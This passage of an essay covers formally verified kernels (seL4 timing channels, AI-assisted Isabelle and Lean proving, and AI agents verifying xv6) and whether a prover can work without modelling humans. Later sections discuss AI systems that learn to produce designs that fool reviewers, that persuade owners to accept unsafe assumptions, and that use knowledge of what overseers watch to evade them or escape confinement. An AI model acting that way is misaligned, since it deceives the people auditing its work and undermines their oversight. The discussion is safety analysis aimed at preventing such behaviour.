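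Toby Murray, with Klein and colleagues, divided the system into partitions and worked out from the access policy which partitions may send information to which. They then defined the extent of a partition P, which is everything that P can observe. It includes what P can read directly and anything that the kernel reads during a system call and then reveals to P. Write s ~P t if the states s and t agree on everything in P's extent, and let Q be the partition that is running. The condition that Murray and the others proved for each step is roughly this:

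- Suppose s ~P t, and s and t also agree on the scheduler's own data.
- If Q may send information to P, suppose that s ~Q t as well.
- Then s′ ~P t′, where s′ and t′ are the states one step later.

Suppose Q holds an encryption key and may not send information to P. Let s and t be identical except that they contain different keys. After Q has run, P must still see the same thing in both cases. This holds for every pair of keys and every program that Q might run, so P can't get a single bit of the key through anything in its extent, even if Q's program is written to send it.

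The threat model behind this theorem assumes that all programs that run after start-up are malicious and work together, and that the attacker knows the code and configuration of the whole system but not the contents of other partitions. The theorem itself does not describe an attacker. It covers collusion because the programs may do anything, including follow a shared plan.

To prove confidentiality, the team had to model the limits that the hardware's memory protection places on each program. In the 2009 proof, a program could change any memory open to user programs, and the model didn't track which program could reach which page. This was enough to show that the kernel works correctly, but programs that can overwrite each other's memory aren't isolated. The added limits are facts about the machine, so the team could write them without knowing anything more about attackers.

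Most of the theorem's content about attackers is in the choice of extent. Suppose the kernel had a system call that reported the machine's total free memory. Q could take more or less memory depending on the key, and P could read the total. If P's extent leaves out the total, the proof fails when P makes the call, because P gets different answers in two states that should look the same to it. If the extent includes the total, the proof fails when Q takes the memory. So the checker will catch the problem whether the person who defines the extent includes the total or leaves it out. seL4 avoids the leak by making each program allocate from memory it already controls.

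The checker can't catch a leak through something missing from the model. Murray and colleagues imagine moving seL4 to a processor with extra registers (small built-in storage slots) that the kernel never reads or clears. One partition could leave a message in them for the next, and the proof might still hold.

The theorem also depends on several decisions about what information partitions may have and what they may do. Every partition may have access to the fixed schedule and count system clock ticks, so partitions can detect that others exist. Only the timer may interrupt the processor, so device drivers have to poll their devices. No partition may destroy a channel it shares with another, because the other could detect the change. The team added some of these restrictions only when the proof exposed a leak. The team also assumed that no device writes directly to memory.

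### Timing and the question of who could have known

Time, beyond those clock ticks, is the most important thing the original model left out. For confidentiality to hold in full, the hardware model would have to include every relevant information channel, and it does not, according to seL4's list of assumptions ("We know this not to be the case").

The best-known leak uses the cache, a small, fast memory where the processor keeps copies of recently used data. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) describes how a spy program, S, can receive a message from another program, T. S first fills the cache with its own data. T then runs, and its data pushes some of S's data out. When S reads its data again, the parts that T displaced take longer to arrive. T can therefore send a secret by choosing which memory to use, without accessing S's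 memory. In a model with no cache and no precise clock, T's actions make no difference to what S can observe.

Researchers working on seL4 have developed a defence that they call time protection. It has three parts:

- The kernel divides the larger caches between programs, so that neither program can displace the other's data.
- It flushes the smaller caches and similar hardware inside the processor core whenever it switches programs, which resets them to a fixed state.
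- It pads the switch by waiting until a fixed time. A flush takes longer when there is more unsaved data, so without the wait its duration could carry a message.

The kernel can't do this alone. An instruction-set manual, the usual agreement between hardware and software, specifies what each instruction does but not how long it takes, so that manufacturers can keep making processors faster. For time protection, the agreement must also guarantee that software can divide or reset every piece of shared hardware state that affects timing. Sison reports that the x86 and Arm processors tested had no instruction for resetting much of the state inside the core. An open-source RISC-V processor now has one, which also does the padding. Buckley and colleagues report that this instruction makes the processor core only 0.4% larger.

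Even with this contract, an exact model of which data sits in a cache would be far too complicated for the proof, and manufacturers leave many of the details unspecified. Buckley and colleagues instead give each program a set of touched addresses, which contains every memory location that the program might use, plus some that it won't. If this set stays inside the program's own part of memory, they can reason about every possible order of reads and writes within it, without knowing which order the processor follows. As of July 2026, the proof that seL4's abstract specification keeps to these sets was still in progress.

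Time protection also shows how easily a policy can permit more than it seems to. Suppose S may send data to T through a shared page of memory, but T must not send anything back. Sison points out that giving T read-only access to the page isn't enough, because T's reads can push other data out of the cache, and S can notice the delay the next time it uses the page. To keep the channel one-way, the kernel must also flush the relevant part of the larger cache.

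All this would have been hard to write into seL4's specification in 2009, although the basic idea was old. Computer scientists had discussed hidden channels since 1973, and researchers had published cache attacks by 2005. When Murray and colleagues published the confidentiality proof in 2013, they named shared caches as a timing channel that it didn't cover. The seL4 team knew about the problem but at first considered a proof infeasible, and nobody had a usable contract with the hardware. To write one, people had to test real processors and find out what software could and couldn't reset.

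This took people who thought like attackers, at least enough to ask what a program could learn with a clock. They could then write down the answer as facts about caches and instructions. A prover given the 2009 model could not have arrived at this question, because the model did not represent execution time.

The contract covers any use of the shared state that software can divide or reset, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But people still choose its limits. The current work assumes a single processor core and leaves out the memory controller and leaks through temperature, power use and sound, so an attack that falls outside these limits would not contradict its theorems.

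### Three hard cases

In the simplest of the three cases, one program must not read or change another's memory. The specification needs facts about interfaces: how the processor translates memory addresses, what each system call does, and which devices can bypass the processor. Only the policy depends on what people want, for example that the payroll program may read the staff records and the web browser may not. The prover receives the policy as a graph, without the reasons behind it, and the proof would be the same if every name in the graph were replaced with a number.

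Proving that shared caches don't leak information requires facts about hardware that the ordinary interface hides, and some of these facts are physical. For example, the padding has to last as long as the slowest possible flush, and the proof assumes a number for that duration. If a flush sometimes takes longer than that on the real hardware, the leak comes back and the proof still passes, so somebody has to measure the hardware or trust its manufacturer. Neither the specification nor the proof depends on facts about what people believe or want.

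Suppose a service handles password recovery by sending a code to the owner's phone, and anyone who enters the code can choose a new password. A prover could show that, for every possible input, nobody can reset the password without entering the right code. But the owner wants a guarantee that nobody else can take over the account. The theorem doesn't provide that, because an attacker can phone the owner, pretend to work for the service and ask for the code.

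The "for all" device fails here because a specification that lets the owner do anything also lets the owner read the code aloud to the attacker, which makes the guarantee false. A better program won't help, because the service can receive the same messages from a thief who enters the code as from an honest owner, and it must then treat them the same way. The service could check for an unfamiliar device, but people who need to recover an account have often just lost their old one. So if honest owners can always recover their accounts this way, a thief who gets the code can too. A prover could establish this without any facts about people.

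The designers might respond with a 72-hour delay before the password changes. The service would notify all of the owner's devices at the start, and any of them could cancel the change. A prover can verify that the software does this, but proving that the owner keeps the account also requires an assumption such as "an owner who did not ask for the change will cancel it within 72 hours". This is a claim about people, and it may well be false if the attacker on the phone has told the owner to ignore the message. Klein and colleagues acknowledge the general problem when they call security "a whole-system question, including the system's human components".

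The specification for password recovery therefore needs facts about people, which somebody has to gather, for instance by testing how often users fall for such calls. Attackers can also change their story after the test. The prover needs only the formal assumption, and it would use the same steps if an automatic alarm cancelled the change instead of a person. But it would accept a naive assumption about users as well as a realistic one, so the people who write the specification have to know how users can be deceived.

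## Whether proving can be done without modelling minds

Checking a finished proof requires no knowledge of people. Finding one is harder, because a prover must choose each step from an enormous number of possibilities. The AI systems that are best at this learned it from things people wrote. The third premise is that an AI could learn this skill without also learning about people.

### How an AI prover works

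Isabelle, Rocq and Lean track a proof state, which lists the goals still to prove and the assumptions available for each. A person or an AI changes the state with a tactic, a command such as "split into cases" or "simplify". *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof as a chain of these states that ends when no goals remain.

Take the program that returns the larger of two numbers, and the condition that its result is at least y. The goal is

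(if x ≥ y then x else y) ≥ y

An AI might propose splitting on whether x ≥ y. The checker carries out the step and returns two goals. The first is to show x ≥ y assuming x ≥ y, which the AI closes by citing the assumption. The second is to show y ≥ y, which follows because every number is at least itself. If the AI cites a lemma that doesn't exist, the checker rejects the step and leaves the proof state unchanged.

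The checker accepts some bad steps. For example, the AI could propose to prove x ≥ y without a case split. The step is valid because x ≥ y would imply the original goal, but x ≥ y is false when x = 1 and y = 2, so the AI can't finish the proof from there and has to go back.

Much of the engineering in a prover deals with bad proposals. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, built one for seL4's Isabelle proofs. It repeats these steps:

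1. The system takes up to five of the most promising proof states and shows each to a language model, which proposes 128 next steps.
2. Isabelle tries every step. A repair program edits the failures, either by swapping in one of 12 common tactics or by replacing a non-existent lemma name with the real names closest to it in spelling.
3. Other tools search the new states for duplicates and for goals with counterexamples, and the system drops both.
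4. Each remaining state gets a score, which is roughly the average log-probability that the language model gave to the steps leading there.

The search succeeds when a state has no goals left. If the budget runs out first, the system hands its 16 best states to Sledgehammer, an older Isabelle tool that passes goals to automatic solvers.

The third step saves a lot of work. For one seL4 lemma about signed overflow, the same problem that broke the subtraction program, the language model proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2% led to duplicate states, and 52.3% of the rest led to goals with counterexamples, which left about 2,250 worth following up.

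*IsabeLLM* (2026) describes a system that prompts a language model for a complete proof, uses Sledgehammer to fill in the lines that fail, and sends any remaining errors back to the model.

### Results on seL4's own proofs

He and colleagues used FVEL, a public benchmark made from seL4's theorems. They trained small open models on 26,081 of the theorems, which gave 181,887 examples, each pairing a proof state with the step a person took from it. They then tested the system on held-out theorems and compared it with two earlier systems, Selene and FVEL's own prover, and with Isabelle's built-in tools.

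| Method | Theorems proved | Share of all proof lines covered |
|---|---|---|
| Selene (GPT-4o writes the whole proof) | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| FVEL (a fine-tuned model writes the whole proof) | 7.8% | 1.6% |
| Isabelle's basic automatic tactics | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| Sledgehammer alone | 40.3% | 15.0% |
| He and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter model | 77.6% | 36.2% |

The best system proved 2,167 theorems, though a separate count of 692 failures in the same paper would put its success rate nearer 76%. The last column counts the lines in the human proofs of the theorems that each method proved. This is a better guide to labour than the number of theorems, because effort on seL4 grew in proportion to lines of proof. Most of what the system missed was long. It proved about 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs ran to more than ten lines.

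He and colleagues also estimate that their system would save 79.8% of the effort of writing proofs if people supplied the opening lines where it got stuck. Almost all of that figure comes from the 77.6% of theorems that needed no help, and a one-line lemma counts the same as a fifty-line one. The 36.2% is probably closer to what a proof engineer would notice.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, took another approach with AutoReal-Prover, also a 7-billion-parameter model. It receives a theorem and relevant definitions and lemmas, then writes the whole proof in one go without consulting Isabelle. It proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems, or 51.67%. The 660 theorems came from parts of the proof that the seL4 project marks as important, and Zhang and colleagues kept the existing proofs of these theorems out of the training data.

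These percentages don't show which system is better, because the two were tested on different theorems. The choice of theorems can change a score considerably. Selene reached 27.06% with GPT-4 on the 340 theorems in its own evaluation, but 5.6% on the set that He and colleagues used.

Both projects re-proved single lemmas whose proofs already existed. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the results, because He and colleagues found little overlap between the machine's proofs and the human ones, and in one case the machine took 29 steps to do what the engineers had done with a single compound command. But for every lemma in the test, an engineer had already found a statement that was both provable and useful, and had proved the lemmas it relied on. Much of the labour in the original project went into this work, since the team had to discover the invariants as well as prove them.

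New verification work would be a harder test. In June 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the seL4 proofs, announced the first correctness proof for a version of the kernel that supports mixed-criticality systems. In these systems, vital and less vital tasks share a processor. This version makes wide-ranging changes to the kernel, so a prover doing the same job would have had to work out which old invariants no longer held and what should replace them.

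Larger models have since taken on jobs closer to this. He and colleagues gave two leading models of late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, an seL4 lemma with a three-line proof, and both failed. Within a year, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. Those proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor description. AI agents have also verified a whole small kernel, xv6. Machines can clearly do the proving, but all of these were first trained on a great deal of human writing.

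### What the successful provers learned from

The agents that verified Signal run on Gemini (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*). Gemini and Claude are general-purpose language models, trained to predict text that includes stories, arguments and advice. Predicting what a character will do next is easier with some idea of what the character wants and believes, so these language models very likely contain models of minds, whether or not they use them to find proofs.

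Training on proofs adds a little more modelling of minds. He et al. trained their model to predict the step that an seL4 engineer took from a given proof state, and the search prefers states that such an engineer would probably have reached. This is a very narrow prediction of what people will do. Ahn et al. call their method a "structural imitation of human reasoning" because it looks up how engineers got through similar sequences of proof states and adapts what they did. Zhang et al. went further and trained AutoReal-Prover on about 200,000 plain-English explanations of proof steps, which another language model had written.

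The two models that He and colleagues used had already been trained on ordinary text. Before training on seL4 proofs, they proved 0.0% and 0.1% of the theorems, even with search. After training on 181,887 seL4 examples, they proved 59.8% and 57.1%, without help from Sledgehammer. The formal examples accounted for nearly all of the improvement, but the earlier training on text may be why so few were enough, so the experiment doesn't show that human text is dispensable. Testing this would require training a network of the same size from random weights on the same examples. It would probably do much worse. A fairer trial would also give it many millions of machine-generated examples to make up for the missing text.

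### Provers that learned without human text

Sledgehammer is the best evidence for the premise on seL4 itself. It proved 40.3% of the theorems without a language model. It still depends on people in other ways, because it selects from lemmas that engineers wrote, and part of the program that selects them learns from earlier proofs. He et al. also ran it on the unfinished parts of 241 theorems that their own search had failed to prove, and it completed none of them.

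A learning system can also make its own training material. *Learning to Prove from Synthetic Theorems* (2020) describes a generator that applies rules of logic to the axioms of a field, so that everything it produces is true. A prover trained on this output, without any human theorems or proofs, proved human-written problems from a standard collection. AlphaGeometry, which solved olympiad-level geometry problems, trained on hundreds of millions of generated problems, though it also relied on a geometry solver that people had designed.

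Minimo goes furthest in doing without people. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) started with a network with random weights and gave it only the axioms of logic, arithmetic or group theory. The network generates a conjecture, with a filter to keep it grammatical, then searches for a proof and trains on what it finds. Early on, it can prove only 10–20% of its conjectures, so it also trains on failed searches. For example, a search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 can't succeed, but it may prove 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, and the network then trains on that proof as though it had been the goal. Without this method, the conjectures stopped being challenging.

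Poesia and colleagues ran five rounds of 200 conjectures in each field. The networks got steadily better at proving human-chosen theorems that were not in their training: 35 from a logic textbook and 10 from a game that teaches Lean. Only the final network for arithmetic could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 for all n and m, which takes induction on the right variable. The longest proofs of the networks' own conjectures had between 7 and 11 steps, depending on the field.

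This is very far from verifying a kernel. Minimo can't save what it has proved and use it as a lemma, and proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer, so the search soon becomes hopeless. The lack of lemmas also affects which conjectures the network invents. Since it can't build up new concepts, it makes problems harder by making them longer. One of its hardest in group theory was that if e = (g⁻¹)² then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where e is the identity element. This limit matters especially for verification because an seL4 proof depends on finding good intermediate statements, which is what Minimo does worst.

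The same drift towards pointless complexity appears in larger systems that set their own problems. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) treats theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. It shows that if the network is well enough connected, a system that wanders from proved theorems to their neighbours can increase its stock of proved theorems exponentially. It also proposes a way to reward variety, so that the system doesn't fill up with artificial problems. But the work is inspired by self-play systems that use language models. Exponential growth also doesn't guarantee that the stock will include anything useful about software.

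Systems that need useful problems usually get them from people. AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, learned by trial and error inside Lean and reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 olympiad, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). A Gemini-based system produced its practice set of about 80 million formal statements by translating about a million problems from ordinary language, according to a summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. Poesia and colleagues mention two older provers, TacticZero and rlCoP, that also learned without human proofs but used human-written problems.

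The third premise holds for small problems and for the parts of seL4 that Sledgehammer can prove. No prover that works without human text has come close to proving a whole kernel. There seems to be no logical reason why one couldn't, but all the evidence for large systems comes from provers that use human text.

### Why an independent prover might be worth having

Building such a prover would take years of research, and Kumar and Garrabrant's main reason for wanting one concerns audits. In their example, an AI designs a transport system for a new city, and people inspect the design before building it. If the AI knows about transport but not about people, a design that looks good probably is good, whereas an AI that also knows what people approve of may have found a design that merely looks good.

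Suppose, for illustration, that half of an AI's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 designs, they approve 45 good and 5 bad, so an approved design is good 90% of the time. Now suppose the AI has learned what reviewers look for, and they approve 80% of its bad designs. They then approve 45 good designs and 40 bad ones, so an approved design is good about 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% for all designs. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that the higher the mark, the less reliably it measures what the student knows.

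Leaving out human models only partly solves the problem. If engineers keep adjusting the AI until reviewers accept a design, the process still favours designs that fool reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only once per review, whereas an AI that models its reviewers can apply it throughout its search.

### The objection that the checker makes all this unnecessary

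In verification, a proof-checking program does the audit. If the program is sound, it rejects invalid proofs no matter how well the prover understands people. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument depends on human judgement in the audit, but checking the proof itself requires no such judgement.

A very capable prover might still find a bug in the checker. Independent checkers are a good defence, since a false proof would have to get past all of them. Lean's checkers include the reference version in C++, two written in Rust and one written in Lean itself (Lean, 2026).

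Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* describes an extreme version of the idea in an imagined conversation. An AI outputs proofs of theorems that people chose beforehand. A verifier reads each proof, outputs a 0 or a 1, and "is then destroyed by thermite". The sceptic agrees that this might be safe but calls it useless, since researchers seldom know exactly which theorem they need, and most of their work is thinking it up. Software verification is a better use for such a machine, because the owners of a kernel do know which theorem they want proved, and reliable confirmation that the proof is valid is very useful to them.

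The reply to the checker objection is that the checker verifies the proof but not the choice of specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, draw on experience at a verification company to argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Research on provers mostly leaves this out. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) reviews several AI provers and observes that all take the specification as given.

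A prover can influence the specification through what it reports when it fails. With the faulty subtraction program, it might report a pair of numbers that breaks the proof or suggest assuming that both numbers are small. A prover that knew the owners were in a hurry could recommend the assumption and argue persuasively that it would never matter. That advice is meant for a human reader, and the audit argument fully applies to it.

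One way to deal with this is to use a prover that knows nothing about people. The other is to limit what the prover may report, for example to the smallest counterexample that a separate program can find. The second is much easier today and works with Claude or Gemini, but it means giving up features that users like, such as the English explanations that AutoReal-Prover writes beside each step to help people inspect the proof. Isabelle checks the steps but not the explanations. No limit on the prover's reports will be enough if an AI also drafts the specification.

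Limiting reports also leaves some of Kumar and Garrabrant's worries unaddressed. Many current provers are agents that run programs and edit files, and a proof checker checks only the proofs they submit. Knowing what its overseers watch would help an agent trying to evade them. People can confine such an agent to a closed environment, but they then depend on it staying closed, whereas a prover without that knowledge would be less dangerous if it got out.

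### What the restriction would cost

Critics of Kumar and Garrabrant's post object that AI systems without human models would be much less useful. They argue that an AI could behave in a vast number of ways, of which people want only a few, and that each bit of information about what people want halves the number of candidates. The most useful systems will take in the most bits and interpret them correctly. A system that does this understands people well, even if its designers don't call that understanding a human model. They conclude that avoiding human models limits performance.

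This is a strong argument for most tasks, but proving is unusual because the information about what people want can stay outside the AI. seL4's designers put what they wanted into the specification, and a prover doesn't need their reasons to prove that the code meets it. Those reasons might still help, since what a piece of code is for can suggest why it works, but the prover can also search the code for that explanation.

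The critics' second objection, about strategy, is more damaging. Avoiding human models helps only if developers can accept weaker systems, which might require worldwide coordination or one developer with a long lead. Anyone who wants verified software in December 2026 can use a general model trained on a wide range of text, and few will wait for a restricted one. The objection is a little weaker for proving, because a weak prover takes longer but its proofs are no less correct. A restricted prover would only need to be good enough to finish the job at an acceptable cost. It could also be reserved for the few systems where people worry most about what the prover might do.

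### People in the formal material

Even a prover that reads only formal proofs will learn something about the people who wrote them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect every task, even one as abstract as a puzzle, to leak a little information about its human origins.

Lemma names are the most obvious way in which proving draws on knowledge of how engineers think. The lemma that both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 failed to prove is called cap_swap_valid_objs, and it concerns swapping capabilities while keeping all objects valid. Anyone who knows the engineers' habits can guess what it is about, and can guess the names of lemmas they haven't seen. AI provers constantly guess names and often get them wrong. A study by He and colleagues examined 5.4 million rejected steps from failed searches and found that in about 61% of them the model had cited something that didn't exist, nearly always a lemma. Their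 repair program looks for real names with similar spelling, which helps partly because people give related lemmas similar names. The repairs led to proofs of 24.7% of the theorems for which the model had at first proposed no valid step.

Some traces of human thinking are harder to remove than comments, which explain intentions but can be deleted. Engineers mark certain lemmas for tactics to use automatically, so a prover can learn which ones experts found useful. It can also learn a good deal about what people find interesting or hard from the choice of theorems, as in the 80 million statements derived from mathematics problems. Some specifications also contain explicit claims about people, as the one for password recovery did.

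Leaving minds out was meant to avoid particular dangers, such as an AI that can tell which mistakes its overseers will miss. Knowing how tired reviewers read a long list of assumptions would help an AI predict those mistakes a lot, while knowing that engineers put "valid" in the names of certain lemmas would hardly help. A prover is far more likely to learn how reviewers read from ordinary text than from Isabelle files. Some critics conclude that almost any practical concept is human and that only fundamental physics would be safe, but that standard is too strict to be useful.

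### How anyone could tell

Since every prover will know something about people, a test should measure how much, and above all whether it includes the dangerous kind.

The training record gives the most direct evidence of whether a prover models minds. If a network began with random weights and trained only on what a generator derived from axioms, any information it contains about people must have come through the design of the generator or the choice of axioms, both of which people can examine. A model trained on text cannot be checked this easily.

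To measure how much a prover trained on human proofs relies on names and comments, researchers could replace every name in the proofs with a number, delete the comments, retrain the prover and compare its scores. Without retraining, a lower score might only mean that the new names were unfamiliar. The comparison wouldn't show what else the prover knew, because a model first trained on ordinary text could score as well as before and still understand people.

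Researchers can train a small classifier on a prover's internal activity to look for knowledge about people that the prover has but doesn't use. For example, they might test whether the classifier can predict which missing conditions human reviewers will overlook, since a prover would need that knowledge to mislead them. Success would give some reason for concern, but failure wouldn't show that the knowledge is absent, because the classifier may have been too weak to find it.

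A more demanding test would train the prover itself to predict what reviewers overlook, and count how many examples it needs. If it needs at least as many as a network with random weights, its earlier training probably gave it little information about people. If it needs fewer, it might just be better at learning in general. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that training a network from random weights on formal derivations alone, before ordinary text, helps it acquire skills later. A better comparison is therefore with a network of the same size trained only on machine-generated derivations. If the prover needs far fewer examples than that network, it probably picked up something about people from its training.

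## An operating system proved by two people and many AI agents

The project closest to the proposed division of labour used general language models as its prover. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how two MIT researchers verified the xv6 operating system with many copies of Anthropic's Claude working in parallel. The researchers did not have to read the proofs, because Rocq checked them, but their work went well beyond specifying what xv6 should do.

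### The kernel and its proof

xv6 is a teaching system from 2006, and MIT's *Xv6, a simple Unix-like teaching operating system* explains that its developers later moved it to RISC-V, an open processor design. It offers a simplified Unix, in which programs can start other programs, open files and pass data to each other through pipes. The kernel is small but hard to verify. It runs on several processor cores at once (the proof covers eight), interrupts can arrive while the kernel itself is running, and the disk writes to memory on its own. seL4's proof covers a single core and leaves out devices that write to memory.

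In *Hyperkernel*, Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues had earlier based a verified kernel on xv6, but they redesigned its interface to avoid unbounded loops so that an automatic solver could do the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich left xv6 almost unchanged, apart from fixing bugs and removing some debugging features meant for students.

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Kernel code | 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 instructions |
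| Rocq development | 1,597,440 lines, of which conventional tools generated 331,166 |
| Elapsed time | 102 days |
| Agent sessions | 492, which started another 2,765 sub-agent runs |
| Prompts that people typed | 6,058, with 160,091 words in total |
| Time that Claude was running | 2,153 hours, summed over sessions |
| Cost of Claude subscriptions | under $3,000, not counting rented computers |
| Bugs found | 13 |

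The figures for sessions, prompts and running time are slightly low, because the software had deleted about 9% of the session records.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich published their first version on 3 September 2026, reporting 77 days of work, 1.3 million lines and a theorem about the kernel alone. Over another 25 days of work, they added proofs about the programs that run on the kernel, a more realistic model of memory and a theorem about what appears on the screen. An agent later translated everything into Lean, which halved the length of the proof and made checking about five times faster. When one of them switched the project to Lean, the other barely noticed, because they rarely discussed syntax with the agents.

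The proof is about the bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler. For example, xv6 needs to turn a distance in memory into a position in a list whose entries are 360 bytes long, which means dividing by 360. To avoid the slow division instruction, the compiler divides by 8 with a bit shift and replaces the remaining division by 45 with multiplication by a number M, chosen so that 45 × M leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2⁶⁴. For a distance of 720, the shift gives 90, and 90 × M = 2 × (45 × M), which the processor's 64-bit arithmetic reduces to 2, the correct position. This method works only because the distance is always a multiple of 360, and the xv6 proof had to establish both that fact and the arithmetic.

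Any change to the source code moves addresses throughout the compiled kernel and breaks proofs that mention them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proofs 26 times to match new versions of xv6, work that few human proof engineers would have put up with. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours because a new check in the C code had changed a specification as well as the addresses.

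### What the theorem promises

Suppose somebody turns on the machine and types "echo hello world", a command that prints its own arguments. According to the theorem, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few permitted error messages, for instance if memory has run out.

To put it more generally, let h be the history of the machine as seen from outside, with every power-on, every power-off and every byte that passes through the console. For every run of the hardware model that starts with xv6's kernel in memory and its original files on disk,

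disciplined(h) implies legal(h)

Here disciplined(h) means that the user has typed only commands the theorem covers, and legal(h) means that the output is what those commands may print. The commands include "echo", "cat" (which prints a file) and "grep" (which searches text), and users can combine them with pipes and save their output in files. If someone saves the word "again" in a file, cuts the power, restarts the machine and searches that file for the letter a, the search must print "again".

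This short guarantee depends on many parts of the system. To print "hello world" and nothing else, the shell has to read the command correctly, and the kernel has to find the right program on the disk, load it, give it memory and switch between processes correctly. A buffer overflow or a badly timed interrupt that corrupted the output would contradict the theorem.

The user can also type "echo xx > /sh", which overwrites the shell with junk. That input is not disciplined, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the output from then on, even after a restart. It does guarantee that the kernel's invariants still hold.

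The theorem covers hostile programs in a similar way. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added to xv6 a simple sandbox that blocks a program from opening or deleting files and from killing other processes. Once a user runs an unknown program in this sandbox, the theorem allows any output until the next restart, because the program might print a fake prompt and pretend to be the shell. But the program can't change any file, except through files already open when it started, and the theorem fully specifies the next session again.

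The proof behind this is a good example of the "for all" device. It shows that, for a user program at any address and with anything in its registers and memory, every possible instruction either leaves the kernel's protections intact or hands control to the kernel. Because the proof had to cover every instruction, it turned up a surprising case without anyone having to imagine an attacker who would try it. RISC-V lets an ordinary program put its processor core to sleep, but the invariant for running user programs required the core to be awake. This is harmless because the next timer interrupt wakes the core, and weakening the invariant was enough to complete the proof.

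The theorem doesn't cover progress. It restricts what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a system that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 in an emulator and see the output appear. Their lock specification requires the kernel to acquire locks in a fixed order, which in practice prevents one kind of deadlock, but the final theorem doesn't guarantee this either.

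It also doesn't cover leaks between processes. A program on xv6 can't corrupt the kernel's memory, but nobody has proved that it can't learn another program's secrets. seL4's confidentiality theorem rules out such leaks between partitions. Anyone who wanted to run an untrusted program beside one that holds an encryption key would need a further theorem and probably changes to xv6.

### How the intermediate specifications cancel out

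The agents wrote about 85,000 lines of specifications for the kernel's functions, and people could be fairly relaxed about auditing them because of how the pieces of the proof fit together.

The project uses concurrent separation logic, a method for proving things about programs that share memory. Before code can access a memory location, its proof must own that location, and no two proofs can own the same location at once. While a lock is free, it owns the data it protects. When a function acquires the lock, ownership of the data passes to that function. Suppose a function f acquires a lock, adds one to a shared counter and releases the lock. While f holds the lock, the proofs for code on other cores can't own the counter, so the proof of f doesn't have to account for those cores.

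An agent might get the specification of "acquire" wrong in several ways:

- If it promises too much, such as ownership of the counter while another core holds the lock, the proof of "acquire" fails.
- If it promises too little and never mentions the counter, "acquire" is easy to prove, but the proof of f gets stuck when f tries to change the counter.
- If it demands something impossible, such as owning the same location twice, "acquire" is trivial to prove because nobody can ever meet the demand. The proof of f then fails, since f has to meet it.

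The same applies to the functions that call f, to their callers, and so on back to the first instruction the processor runs at power-on. There the proof can assume only the starting state of the hardware model, which includes the kernel's bytes and the original disk. It must also show that this state satisfies every invariant used along the way. seL4's theorems have a gap here because its boot code is unverified.

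One of the bugs was in xv6's console output, which had two routes, one for user programs and one for the kernel's own messages. The agents proved each route correct on its own, but each proof assumed exclusive ownership of the console device, so the two could not be combined in the final theorem. The conflict was real because the routes shared no lock and could together overflow the device's buffer.

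What remains to be trusted is the statement of the final theorem and the definitions it depends on. These come to 4,627 lines, less than 0.4% of what the agents wrote:

| What the definitions describe | Lines |
|---|---|
| What each command may print, and related conditions | 1,591 |
| The console, disk and interrupt controller | 1,797 |
| The machine as a whole and its shared memory | 1,202 |
| The original disk contents | 37 |

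The official RISC-V processor model adds another 21,212 lines. People also have to trust Rocq's checker, the program that translates the processor model into Rocq, and a script that copies the kernel's bytes into it.

By Kaashoek and Zeldovich's count, agents wrote every line that conventional tools didn't generate, including the trusted definitions. The project therefore fits the weak version of the division, although the two of them designed much of what the agents drafted.

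### Testing the model of the hardware

About two-thirds of the 4,627 lines describe the machine rather than what xv6 should do on it. A mistake in that part could leave the theorem valid but wrong about real computers, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested their model of the machine.

They wrote 77 short assembly programs and compared the model with three reference systems: QEMU, the software emulator that xv6 was written for; a VisionFive 2, which is a physical RISC-V board; and CVA6, an open processor design that they ran in simulation. Each test program leaves its results in 4,096 bytes of memory. For each result they observed, they had to prove that the model could produce the same one. The aim was to show that

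observed results ⊆ results that the model allows

The model must allow everything the real machine can do, because the theorem covers only what the model allows. A model that allows more than that makes the proof harder, but the theorem still covers the real machine.

Shared memory is a classic source of this mistake. Suppose memory locations A and B both contain 0. One core writes 1 to A and then reads B, while another writes 1 to B and then reads A. If memory handled these operations one at a time, in order, at least one core would read a 1. But on many processors, a write can wait in a buffer while the core continues, so both cores can read 0. The project's original memory model did not allow such delays, and tests on QEMU produced results it could not reproduce. Kaashoek and Zeldovich replaced it with a model that allows delayed writes, and later allowed some reads to happen out of order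 too.

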